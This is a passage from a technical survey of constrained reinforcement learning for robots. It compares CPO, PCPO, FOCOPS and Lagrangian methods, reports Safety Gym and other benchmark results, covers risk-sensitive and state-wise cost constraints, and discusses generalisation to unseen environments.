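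A small policy update can produce an ε of 0.1, so that value is not pessimistic. In the earlier example, cutting the corner has a cost advantage of +5. Suppose the current policy does this 10% of the time. Advantages average to zero under the current policy, so the cost advantages of its other actions in that state must average about −0.56. If an update raises the 10% to 12%, the new policy's average cost advantage there is 0.11. The KL divergence in that state is only about 0.002, well inside the trust region.

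The bound is so loose because it assumes that small differences between the policies add up in the worst possible way. At δ = 0.01, up to 7% of the action probability can move. The formula then allows the shares of time spent in each state to differ by a total of 14, although the most they can differ is 2, since each policy's shares sum to 1. The exact identity gives a tighter bound with the same ε. Whatever states π′ visits, its average cost advantage cannot exceed ε, so its cost is at most ε/(1−γ) = 10 above that of π. For a policy that starts within the limit, this is fourteen times tighter than Proposition 2, but a policy with a cost limit of 10 could still reach 20. The algorithm cannot check either bound during training, because ε depends on states that the robot may never have visited.

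The guarantee becomes informative when steps are small enough. With ε held at 0.1, an excess of at most 1 requires δ to be about 0.0000005. In practice ε also shrinks as the two policies get closer, so a somewhat larger δ might be enough. Proposition 2 measures the excess from d at every update, not from the previous policy's cost, so excesses cannot accumulate as long as each update has a solution. At the settings of the 2017 experiments, where γ was 0.995, the permitted excess is about 5,600ε and the largest possible discounted cost is 200. The theorem rules out very little at that step size, so the paper's claim of "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" depends on its experiments.

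### From the update to a change in weights

CPO cannot solve its update exactly for a neural network, so it approximates each part near the current weights. It treats predicted reward and predicted cost as linear functions of the change in weights, x, with gradients g and b. It treats the KL divergence as quadratic, since the divergence and its slope are both zero when nothing changes. With c = J_C(π) − d, the problem becomes

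maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ,

where the matrix H describes how quickly the divergence grows in each direction. The trust region is now an ellipsoid around the current weights, and the cost constraint cuts it with a flat plane. CPO looks for the point furthest in the direction of g that is inside the ellipsoid and on the safe side of the plane.

A network can have thousands of weights, but this problem has only two constraints and hence two multipliers. Its dual, the version of the problem in which one searches over multipliers instead of weights, is therefore small. The solution has the form

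x = (1/ρ) H⁻¹(g − νb),

where ρ is the multiplier on the trust region and ν the multiplier on cost. ν does the job that λ does in PPO-Lagrangian. For a single cost constraint, Achiam and colleagues give formulas for both, so the algorithm needs no search.

A policy with two weights shows how the step changes with the current cost. Let d = 25, g = (3, 4) and b = (0, 50), so that only the second weight affects cost. Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.005, so that the step can be at most 0.1 long.

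| Current cost | Change in weights | ν | Predicted cost | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | (0.060, 0.080) | 0 | 19 | +0.50 |
| 22 | (0.080, 0.060) | 0.035 | 25 | +0.48 |
| 24 | (0.098, 0.020) | 0.068 | 25 | +0.37 |
| 27 | (0.092, −0.040) | 0.106 | 25 | +0.11 |
| 35 | (0, −0.100) | recovery | 30 | −0.40 |

At a cost of 15, no step within the trust region can reach the limit, so CPO takes the same step as TRPO. At 22, that step would bring the cost to 26, so CPO turns it towards the first weight. At 27, the policy already violates the constraint, but part of the trust region is within the limit, and CPO can step there while still gaining some reward. At 35, no point in the trust region is within the limit, so CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows.

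The formulas contain H⁻¹, which takes a lot of computation. The policy for the four-legged robot in the 2017 experiments has about 4,500 weights, so H has about 20 million entries. CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H, without storing or inverting the matrix.

The resulting step solves a problem built from linear and quadratic approximations, so it can violate the actual constraints. CPO therefore finishes with a backtracking line search. It tries the full step, recalculates the predicted cost and the KL divergence on the batch, and shortens the step until both are acceptable. This check detects errors from the linear approximation, but it reuses the same states, so errors in the predicted cost remain.

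### A multiplier without memory

As the table shows, CPO differs from PPO-Lagrangian mainly in calculating ν afresh at every update from the current cost, the limit and the two gradients. If one batch has a cost of 35 and the next a cost of 15, ν falls to zero immediately, while PPO-Lagrangian's λ would still be high, as in its worked example. CPO's policy update also uses the limit directly.

Achiam and colleagues present this as the crucial difference from earlier methods. It also removes the need to choose a learning rate for the multiplier, which they say can be hard.

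However, CPO keeps no record of failed corrections, so it can repeat them. Suppose its predicted cost is too low by 2 at every update. Starting from a cost of 27, it computes a step that should bring the cost to 25, but the cost ends up at 27 again, and it computes the same step. A stored multiplier would keep rising as long as the cost stayed above 25. Proportional control without an integral term has the same weakness as CPO.

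CPO also does not smooth out noise in the measured cost. In the table, raising the measured cost from 22 to 27 reverses the direction in which the second weight changes.

### Further approximations and a safety margin

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) attributes CPO's errors to the limited sample of episodes, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the approximate inverse of H. It adds that the steps CPO needs to recover from the resulting constraint violations may not always work well in practice.

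The CPO implementation in the OmniSafe library (2023) adds more approximations. It stops the conjugate gradient method after a fixed number of iterations and can estimate H from only part of the batch. Its line search multiplies the step by 0.8 after each failure and leaves the policy unchanged after 20 failures, even if the policy is over the cost limit. While the cost is above the limit, the search accepts any step that does not raise the predicted cost, so an accepted step may not bring the policy back within the limit.

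The code also scales cost differently from the paper. It computes c from the average total cost of an episode but b from the average cost advantage of a single step, and the update routine does not multiply b by 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, this makes every change in weights appear to affect cost 100 times less than in the paper's formula. The whole trust region can then seem safe when the policy is slightly below the limit, and unsafe when it is slightly above. The algorithm would switch between pure reward steps and pure recovery steps, with little of the gradual adjustment in the middle rows of the table. Results for "CPO" can therefore depend on the implementation.

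Achiam and colleagues expected approximation errors and added a margin, which they call cost shaping. They constrain a larger cost C⁺ = C + Δ, where Δ is never negative. If the expected total of C⁺ is within the limit, that of C must be too. In their experiments, Δ is a small neural network's estimate of the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. A robot outside a hazard zone with a 40% chance of entering it soon receives a cost of 0.4 instead of 0. The algorithm therefore receives a signal before the unsafe event, and a rare cost becomes easier to learn from.

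The size of this margin depends on how often the robot comes near unsafe states and how well the network predicts them, not on Proposition 2. The margin could not cover an excess of 140. In experiments comparing CPO with and without the margin, it offset almost all of the approximation error, but CPO nearly stayed within the limit even without it.

### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks, Circle and Gather. Circle has the same layout as the Ant-Circle task described earlier. In Gather, the robot receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and a cost of 1 for each bomb. The researchers trained a point mass and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a simple humanoid on Circle only.

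| Task | Steps per episode | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | up to 500 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | up to 1,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 |
| Ant-Gather | up to 500 | 0.2 |

The comparison method was primal-dual optimisation, which stores a multiplier and updates it with the same rule as PPO-Lagrangian. It used the same kind of trust-region step and line search as CPO, so the experiment mainly tested how the two methods choose the multiplier. The experiment also included TRPO without a constraint, which confirmed that the most rewarding behaviour in these tasks breaks the limit.

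CPO approximately kept the limit in all five tasks, and in the two point-mass tasks its cost followed the limit almost exactly. The primal-dual method usually ended within the limit but did not stay there throughout training. In Ant-Circle its cost was acceptable until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run, and then rose sharply. A robot that can barely move seldom leaves the safe strip, so the multiplier grows little during that period. Once the robot could run, the penalty was too small, and it could only increase slowly. At the learning rate of 0.01 used in the experiments, even an excess of 100 raises the multiplier by only 1 per iteration.

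Starting with a heavier penalty did not solve the problem. In the point-mass tasks, an initial multiplier of 1,000 kept the policy within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Achiam and colleagues argue that a high initial multiplier would not be enough in general, because it could fall while the policy stayed within the limit and then be too low when the robot learned a new skill.

The experiments support the claim that a recalculated multiplier responds faster, but the conditions favoured CPO in some respects. Each Ant-Circle batch had 100,000 steps, or at least 200 episodes, which made the measured cost much less noisy than in the 20-episode batch considered earlier. Except in Point-Gather, the main comparison also plotted the enlarged cost C⁺ rather than the cost of unsafe states alone. The baseline updated its multiplier using only an integral term. Three years later, researchers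 including two of the CPO paper's four authors proposed adding proportional and derivative terms.

For the ant and the humanoid, Achiam and colleagues also had to make CPO's method for estimating cost advantages give less weight to distant costs. Without this change, the method greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient, and CPO took unsafe steps. In the two-weight example, if CPO estimates b as (0, 100) when it is really (0, 50), a step predicted to lower the cost by 4 lowers it by only 2.

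Achiam (2021) recounts in his thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that the Safety Gym benchmark later exposed the limits of CPO and led to the work on PID control of the multiplier.

### Projecting back to the limit

CPO's recovery step ignores reward completely. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* that this can slow learning. Their method, PCPO, always begins with a reward step, which is the TRPO step taken as though there were no constraint. If the predicted cost is then above the limit, PCPO moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. Nearness can be measured by KL divergence or by ordinary distance between weights.

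In the two-weight example, both measures give the same result. From a cost of 22, the reward step is (0.06, 0.08) and its predicted cost is 26. The projection lowers the second weight by 0.02, so the complete step is (0.06, 0.06), compared with (0.08, 0.06) for CPO. PCPO gains less predicted reward, 0.42 instead of 0.48, because it does not use the room that the projection leaves in the trust region.

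The methods differ much more when the starting cost is 35. PCPO's reward step raises the predicted cost to 39, and the projection then lowers it to 25. The complete step, (0.06, −0.20), is about 0.21 long, more than twice the radius of the trust region. CPO would stay inside the trust region and reach a predicted cost of 30. PCPO's predicted return to the limit is therefore faster, but it relies on the linear prediction far from the current weights, where that prediction is least accurate.

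Yang and colleagues' worst-case bound for PCPO reflects this risk. If the current policy is within the limit, the bound is the same as CPO's. If the policy's cost exceeds the limit by v, δ + v²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b) replaces δ in the bound. For the policy with a cost of 35, this increases the term from 0.005 to 0.025 and makes the permitted excess about 2.2 times larger for the same ε.

"Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" reports tests of PCPO on Circle, Gather and two traffic tasks, one with traffic lights and one with self-driving vehicles at a bottleneck. It reports 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods on average. At equal reward, violations were 66 times lower than CPO's in Point-Circle and 15 times lower in Point-Gather. The version that measured distance between weights satisfied the constraint better, while the version that used KL divergence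 gave steadier rewards.

Step size may explain part of PCPO's advantage over CPO. Yang and colleagues set δ to 0.0001 for every method, a hundredth of the value in the CPO paper. That makes each CPO recovery step ten times shorter, but a PCPO projection covers the whole predicted distance to the limit regardless of δ. CPO therefore takes much longer to correct a policy that starts above the limit. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the same results that PCPO does not consistently outperform CPO.

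### Updating without the matrix H

PCPO still needs H. The method of Zhang and colleagues, first order constrained optimization in policy space (FOCOPS), does not. It starts from the same update as CPO but asks for the best new action probabilities in each state, without requiring that a neural network can produce them. That problem has a solution in closed form. The ideal new policy multiplies the old probability of each action by

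exp( (A_R − νA_C)/β )

and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Here ν is again the multiplier on cost, and β, the multiplier on the trust region, determines how strongly the policy reacts to advantages. For the robot at the corner, with a reward advantage of +1 and a cost advantage of +5, β = 1.5 and ν = 0.1 multiply the probability of cutting it by 1.40 before rescaling. With ν = 1 the factor is 0.07.

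FOCOPS then trains the network to match this ideal policy, using ordinary gradient steps on the batch. It leaves out states where the new policy has moved too far from the old one, and it stops when the average KL divergence exceeds δ. FOCOPS avoids CPO's linearised constraint and conjugate gradients, and its code is much simpler.

Calculating the right β and ν for each update would require summing over every action in every state, which is impractical for large problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep β fixed and carry ν over between updates, adjusting it by PPO-Lagrangian's rule and optionally capping it. As a result, FOCOPS does not respond immediately to a change in cost, as CPO does. The worst-case bound of Proposition 2 applies to the ideal policy with the correct multipliers, not to the network, which only approximates a policy with approximate multipliers.

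Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on six simulated robots that earn reward for moving but have a speed limit, set at half the speed of a robot trained without constraints. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

| Robot | Cost limit | CPO cost | FOCOPS cost | CPO reward | FOCOPS reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 100.25 | 102.75 | 1,406 | 1,830 |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 150.05 | 152.36 | 1,471 | 1,612 |
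| Hopper | 82.75 | 80.39 | 81.84 | 1,167 | 1,953 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 15.83 | 18.63 | 3,953 | 4,530 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 23.88 | 25.29 | 20 | 32 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 78.12 | 81.27 | 1,040 | 2,486 |

FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO on all six robots. CPO's average cost was below the limit on every robot, while FOCOPS exceeded it by 0.2% on HalfCheetah and 3% on Swimmer, both within the margin of error. Some of the extra reward may come from using more of the permitted cost, since a faster robot usually earns more. That cannot explain the result in the FOCOPS paper's version of Ant-Circle, where the limit was 50. CPO and FOCOPS finished with almost the same cost there, 50.0 and 49.9, but FOCOPS earned about two and a half times as much reward.

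## How closely the cost limit is kept on the training tasks

Most of the experiments so far come from papers that each introduced one algorithm and used their own tasks, limits and settings. Benchmarks compare several algorithms on the same tasks. In these comparisons, PPO-Lagrangian usually ends training with an average cost near or below the limit, while CPO has often ended well above it. The averages combine training runs with very different costs, and they don't show the cost of individual episodes.

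### How Safety Gym measures cost

Safety Gym combines three robots with three tasks. The Point robot moves on a flat plane, with one motor for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo is the 12-jointed, four-legged robot from the PID experiments. In the Goal task the robot moves to a series of marked positions, in Button it presses whichever button is highlighted, and in Push it pushes a box to a marked position. Each combination of robot and task has two levels with constraints, which makes 18 environments. Level 2 contains many more unsafe objects than level 1.

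The unsafe objects are hazard zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving obstacles called gremlins. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, so hitting two vases at once adds no more cost than hitting one. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues add up the cost without discounting. Their limit of 25 therefore allows the robot to be unsafe 2.5% of the time. Because cost is counted per step, a robot that crosses a hazard zone slowly builds up more cost than one that crosses it quickly.

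Ray and colleagues divide each run's final reward, and its cost per step during training, by the scores of PPO trained without a constraint. For violations they compare only the excess over the limit:

max(0, J_C − d) / (J_C of unconstrained PPO − d).

A score of 0 means that the policy stays within the limit, and a score of 1 means that it exceeds the limit by as much as an unconstrained robot does. Runs below the limit score 0 rather than a negative number, so they don't offset runs above it. An algorithm whose runs scatter evenly around the limit would therefore still have a small positive average score.

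### Early comparisons of CPO and Lagrangian methods

Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times in each of the 18 environments, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo. The table gives the averages.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violation | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
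| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

If an unconstrained robot had a cost of 125, 100 above the limit, these scores would mean that PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit by about 3 and CPO by about 59. CPO's reward was more than three times PPO-Lagrangian's, but the benchmark ranks any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that keeps it.

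As Ray and colleagues note, this contradicts the 2017 experiments, in which CPO kept the limit more closely. They blame CPO's approximation errors and infer that the new tasks are harder. They also left out cost shaping, which provided a safety margin in the original experiments, and used only 30 episodes per batch for Point and Car, compared with at least 200 in Ant-Circle. Both differences may have contributed. CPO recalculates its multiplier from each batch, so the noise in small batches affects it more than it affects the Lagrangian methods.

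The Lagrangian methods often kept within the cost limit by accomplishing very little of the task. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian's normalised reward was 0.00 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.05, although the same robot learned to walk when trained without constraints. CPO's reward with Doggo was 0.55, but its violation score was 1.07, slightly worse than with no constraint.

Better tuning can't lower the values in the table's last column past a certain point. Ray and colleagues point out that algorithms of this kind learn only from fresh experience, so they have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

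In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the Safety Gym benchmark after developers stopped supporting a software component it relied on. They added two robots, a racing car and a four-legged ant, and new tasks, including versions of Circle and speed-limited running. They also published their own implementations of 16 algorithms and reported each algorithm's cost as a multiple of the limit.

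In Ji and colleagues' tests, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost exceeded the limit on 6 of the 20 navigation tasks, and CPO's did on 12. PPO-Lagrangian's cost reached 2.56 times the limit when the ant ran in a circle, and CPO's reached 4.01 times when the ant pressed buttons. On the six running tasks, CPO always stayed within the limit, and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it once, by 11%. The PID version exceeded the limit on 11 navigation tasks, but Ji and colleagues conclude that PID control improves safety because its cost was far above the limit less often than PPO-Lagrangian's during training. An algorithm can do better on that measure and still produce a final policy that exceeds the limit.

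These counts depend on the code as well as the algorithm. On the Goal task with the Point robot, Ji and colleagues' PPO-Lagrangian ended at 1.50 times the limit, while OpenAI's earlier code for the same algorithm ended at 0.77 times. Three implementations of CPO ended at 1.10, 1.99 and 2.05 times the limit on that task. Each of these figures comes from ten evaluation rounds and about three seeds, so chance accounts for some of the spread. (A seed determines the random numbers in a training run, including the network's starting weights.)

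*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared eight algorithms that all use TRPO for policy updates, so it did not test PPO-Lagrangian. Its robots include drones and robot arms, and some of its hazards chase the robot. The results follow the same pattern as those in Safety Gym. Lagrangian methods were generally the safest but gave up a lot of reward on complex robots. CPO and its relative PCPO earned nearly as much reward as unconstrained TRPO, but had higher costs than the Lagrangian methods.

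Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero, and neither group of methods met it consistently. With a limit of zero, the Lagrange multiplier can never fall and grows whenever the robot does anything unsafe, which may explain part of the lost reward.

### Sixteen settings and ten seeds

Spoor and colleagues ran a larger comparison in a study revised in March 2026. They used four navigation tasks with the Point robot and four velocity tasks, in which a legged robot is rewarded for running but has a speed limit. After the runs with 25 fixed multipliers described earlier, they compared three ways to set the multiplier at two cost limits per task: the fixed value those runs suggested for each limit, the ordinary gradient update, and PID control. They used ten seeds for each setting, for a total of 2,480 training runs, including the earlier ones with fixed multipliers.

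The table shows six of the 16 combinations of task and limit. Each entry is the mean cost over the last 5% of training, with the standard deviation across seeds. The last row counts all 16.

| Task | Limit | Fixed | Gradient | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 8.5 ± 4.8 | 9.1 ± 2.5 | 27.5 ± 2.1 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 25.5 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 0.6 | 30.8 ± 2.0 |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 4.8 ± 3.9 | 19.9 ± 7.7 | 23.4 ± 6.6 |
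| PointButton1 | 25 | 14.1 ± 4.9 | 26.7 ± 2.3 | 24.9 ± 8.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4.8 ± 3.0 | 22.3 ± 15.1 | 16.8 ± 28.3 |
| Walker2d | 400 | 410 ± 319 | 382 ± 59 | 418 ± 25 |
| Settings above the limit | | 7 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

With the gradient update used in standard PPO-Lagrangian, the mean cost exceeded the limit by 1% to 11% in four settings. The fixed multiplier did worse, although finding it took 250 training runs per task. With it, the mean cost was less than a fifth of the limit in one setting and 27% above the limit in another. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of these misses to smoothing the curves from which they read the fixed value.

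PID control exceeded the cost limit by the widest margin. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, its mean cost was 27.47, and its reward was about the same as the gradient update's with a limit of 25. However, Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, which they describe as the most common choice in practice. It had no derivative term, and both other coefficients were 0.0001. The gradient update's learning rate was 0.035, 350 times the integral coefficient. When cost stays 17 above the limit, the integral term raises λ by 0.0017 per iteration, so λ needs almost 600 of the run's 1,750 iterations to rise by 1. The violation may therefore have occurred because λ rose too slowly, and the result is weak evidence about PID control with larger coefficients.

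Among the methods whose mean cost was within the limit, the gradient update earned the most reward in seven settings, PID control in six and the fixed multiplier in two. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit.

### The price of a lower limit

The results for the 25 fixed multipliers also show how much reward a robot gives up when its cost limit is lower. Each multiplier produces a policy with an average cost and an average reward. Plotting reward against cost for these policies gives a return–cost frontier, an estimate of the highest reward available at each level of cost.

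Where the frontier is steep, lowering the limit slightly removes a lot of reward. On PointCircle1, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above that. On PointButton1, the slope hardly changes. Results with the gradient update show the same differences between tasks. When Spoor and colleagues lowered the limit from 25 to 10, reward fell by 71% on PointGoal1 and 92% on PointButton1 but did not fall on PointCircle1. On Walker2d, lowering the limit from 400 to 25 reduced reward by only 8%.

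A limit of 25 can be hard to meet on one task and have almost no effect on another, and the ranking of algorithms can change with the limit. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two or more limits, including one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter. They suggest 20 and 150 for PointCircle1.

The frontier for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. By the earlier occupancy argument, the true frontier is concave, so it cannot have this shape. Either the policies in the middle were not the best available at their cost, or the smoothing distorted the curve. In either case, the measured frontier reflects what PPO learned, and the true optimum may be higher. Preliminary results with another algorithm, soft actor-critic, gave frontiers of different shapes.

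### Variation between training runs

People who train robots usually deploy the policy from one run, so the spread in cost across the ten seeds matters more to them than the mean. On PointCircle1, with a limit of 25, the gradient update had a mean cost of 19.9 and a standard deviation of 7.7. If the costs are normally distributed, about a quarter of runs end above the limit.

On HalfCheetah, costs varied so much between runs that some runs must have broken the limit. PID control had a mean cost of 16.8, which made it the best method within the limit of 25 by Spoor and colleagues' criterion, but its standard deviation was 28.3. Because cost cannot be negative, at least one of the ten runs must have had a cost of 59 or more. At the limit of 400, the fixed multiplier had a mean of 284 and a standard deviation of 428, so by the same reasoning at least one run had a cost above 850.

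Training with a limit below the real one of 25 can help keep runs within it, but the loss of reward varies by task. On PointCircle1, runs trained with a limit of 10 had a mean cost of 9.6 (standard deviation 2.4), well below 25, with no loss of reward. On PointGoal1, a limit of 10 would lose most of the reward. It would also be unnecessary, because costs vary so little between runs there that a limit of about 23 should keep nearly all of them below 25.

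### What an average of 25 allows

Even a run that keeps the limit can contain very bad episodes. If a robot has 39 episodes with no cost and one with a cost of 1,000, its average cost is 25. In Safety Gym, a cost of 1,000 means the robot was unsafe at every step. Another robot that spends 25 steps in a hazard zone in every episode has the same average. Both robots satisfy the expected cost constraint.

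Keeping the average cost at or below 25 limits how often severe episodes can occur. Since cost cannot be negative, the share of episodes with a cost of C or more is at most 25/C, which is 2.5% for C = 1,000 and 25% for C = 100. For C = 1 the formula gives no limit, so the constraint allows an unsafe event in every episode.

The robot with one disastrous episode in 40 is also hard to train. A batch of 20 episodes has a 60% chance of containing no disaster, and its measured cost is then 0. One disaster raises it to 50. PPO-Lagrangian would lower its penalty after most batches, and CPO would usually update the policy as though there were no constraint.

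### Limits on rare and severe episodes

Let Z be the total cost of an episode. A chance constraint limits the probability that Z reaches some level C:

P(Z ≥ C) ≤ p.

With C = 1, the constraint limits the probability of any unsafe event. The robot with one disaster in 40 episodes would satisfy it at p = 5% but not at p = 1%. The robot that is unsafe for 25 steps in every episode would fail at any p below 100%, but with C = 100 it would always pass. The designer therefore has to decide which level of cost matters. An episode that costs 1,000 also counts the same as one that costs exactly C.

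The other common choice is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the mean cost of the worst episodes. If α is the share of episodes that count as the worst, the constraint is

CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d, where CVaR_α(Z) = min over z of [ z + (1/α) × E max(0, Z − z) ].

The best z is the cost that separates the worst share α of episodes from the rest, and the second term adds the average amount by which those worst episodes exceed z. With α = 10%, the worst four of the 40 episodes cost 1,000, 0, 0 and 0, so the CVaR is 250, ten times a limit of 25. The robot with a cost of 25 in every episode has a CVaR of 25. At α = 100%, the CVaR is the average cost, and as α shrinks, it approaches the cost of the worst possible episode.

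Stricter constraints usually lower the reward a policy can get. At the fork described earlier, the short route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 20, while the long route has a reward of 6 and no cost. The table shows how often the robot may take the short route under each constraint.

| Constraint | Short route | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 10 | 50% of episodes | 8.0 |
| Average cost of the worst half at most 10 | 25% | 7.0 |
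| Probability of an unsafe event at most 10% | 10% | 6.4 |
| No unsafe event at all | never | 6.0 |

Both alternatives also need more data. At α = 10%, only two episodes in a batch of 20 count towards the CVaR. For the robot with one disaster in 40 episodes, the estimate would usually be either 0 or 500, although the true value is 250. With a chance constraint, each episode shows only whether an unsafe event occurred. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of such an event is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 episodes in a row without one. At 1,000 steps each, that is 3 million steps, nearly a third of the training that Point and Car received in Safety Gym.

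The existing algorithms can still handle a chance constraint in principle. The designer assigns a cost of 1 when the running total first reaches C, and no cost at any other time. The expected cost then equals the probability in the constraint. The robot's state has to include the running total, because otherwise the cost would depend on information that the policy doesn't receive.

### A limit in every state

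A state-wise constraint applies to each state separately. In the form that Ray and colleagues give, the policy's expected cost in every state s must satisfy

E[c(s, a)] ≤ d, averaged over the actions a that the policy takes in s.

This looks only one step ahead. A robot that is about to slide into a hazard zone may already have no safe action left, so a useful constraint has to cover the future as well. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, describe safety by a function h that is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. They require h(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t. To turn this into one condition per starting state, they use

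F(s) = sum over t of γ^t × (1 if h(s_t) > 0, otherwise 0),

for an episode that starts in s. F is zero exactly when the robot never enters an unsafe state, so the constraint is F(s) ≤ 0 for every possible starting state.

The Lagrangian method now needs a separate multiplier for each starting state. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single multiplier on the summed violations would penalise all states equally, making the policy too cautious in safe places and leaving it unsafe in dangerous ones. A robot has infinitely many states, so researchers train a second neural network, the multiplier network, to output the multiplier λ(s) for any state s.

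Multiplier networks tend to oscillate more than a single multiplier. They respond with the same delay, and the network adds problems of its own. An update meant for state s also changes the multiplier in another state s′, by approximately

learning rate × violation in s × ∇λ(s)·∇λ(s′),

where ∇λ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. In a table with one entry per state, the last factor would be zero. In a network it is usually large for similar states, so a heavy penalty inside a hazard zone spreads to the safe floor beside it. The network can also forget. Once the robot avoids a zone, new batches contain few states from it, and later updates may erase a penalty that the robot still needs.

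Zhang and colleagues propose two changes. The first adds a penalty of (ρ/2)F(s)² to the objective, where ρ is a positive coefficient. The pressure to reduce F(s) then becomes λ(s) + ρF(s), which responds immediately to the current violation, much like the proportional term in PID control. With λ = 2, ρ = 5 and F = 0.4, the pressure rises from 2 to 4. The second change is to calculate the multiplier each state should have, max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)), and train the network to reproduce it, instead of adjusting the network's weights by gradient ascent on the Lagrangian. If the total violation stays too large, the algorithm increases ρ, up to a maximum.

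Zhang and colleagues report that their method was safer, earned more reward and trained more steadily than earlier ones. Their convergence proof is much narrower than these results, because it assumes that the networks can represent every function exactly, that each policy update finds the true optimum, and that expected reward is concave and F convex in the policy. The last assumption does not hold in general, as the discussion of the duality gap showed, and they acknowledge that using the occupancy measure does not readily solve the problem here. Because F is never negative, the target for λ(s) is never below its current value, so the penalties never shrink except through approximation errors. If the robot cannot avoid an unsafe event from some starting state, the penalty there has no upper limit.

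In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, an earlier multiplier network produced steadier and generally higher rewards than a single multiplier, but also higher costs, particularly for the swimming robot and the ant. Its policies were less safe even though its constraint is stricter in theory, because the algorithm was worse at enforcing that constraint.

If a policy satisfies the state-wise constraint, it remains safe when the mix of starting states changes. In the earlier example with open and cramped rooms, the robot would have to be safe in every room of both kinds, so their proportions would not matter. However, the constraint covers only starting states that can occur in training, and only under the physics of the training environment.

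## What happens in environments not seen in training

Outside its training environment, a robot may face a new random layout of the same kind, obstacles in places where they seldom appeared in training, a new cost limit, different physics, or sensors that give different readings. Some of these changes are much harder to handle than others. Policies trained on thousands of random layouts can usually handle a new one. When researchers changed the physics, every constrained algorithm that had learned its task became less safe.

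### New layouts from the same distribution

Safety Gym tests agents on new layouts because it draws a new one for every episode. A run of 10 million steps with the Point robot contains 10,000 layouts. The robot encounters each layout before training uses any data from it, so training adjusts λ using costs from unseen layouts. The results reported earlier for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO therefore already reflect any difficulty caused by new layouts of this kind.

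Results differ when agents train on a small, fixed set of layouts. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a limited number of game levels and tested them on new levels from the same distribution. These early experiments used ordinary reinforcement learning, with a negative reward for touching lava instead of a separate cost with a limit.

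The simpler game was a 5 × 5 grid with one goal and one lava cell. An agent received +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping on lava and 0 if it ran out of time. The algorithm was DQN, in which a network estimates each action's future reward and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Agents that performed perfectly on their training levels still walked into lava on some new ones, even after training on 1,000 levels.

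Two simple changes made these catastrophes much rarer. One was to use an ensemble, which averages the estimates of nine separately trained networks. In one unseen state that Kenton and colleagues show, a single network rated the step into the lava highest, but the average of all nine favoured another move. The other change was to add a blocker, a classifier trained to recognise moves that end in lava. If it rejects the agent's preferred move, the agent tries the next best. With more than 100 training levels, agents with a blocker solved fewer new levels than plain DQN, possibly because the blocker also rejected harmless moves.

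In CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to jump over lava to reach a coin, ensembles did not significantly reduce falls into the lava compared with single agents. Kenton and colleagues trained five PPO agents on each set of 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels, then let them vote or averaged their policies. They suspect that timing explains why the results differed from those in the grid. In the grid, the agent touches lava one step after the wrong move, whereas in CoinRun it commits itself when it jumps and lands in the lava several steps later. After training on 10 levels, disagreement between the five agents' value estimates helped to predict a fall one step ahead, but by then the agent is already in the air. The disagreement was less useful for predictions ten steps ahead and for agents trained on more levels.

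CoinRun also gave the same reward of −5 for falling into lava and for running out of time. An agent that could not find a safe way across therefore had no reason to prefer waiting to a reckless jump. A separate cost for lava would have given it a reason to wait, so the experiment does not show how a constrained agent would have behaved.

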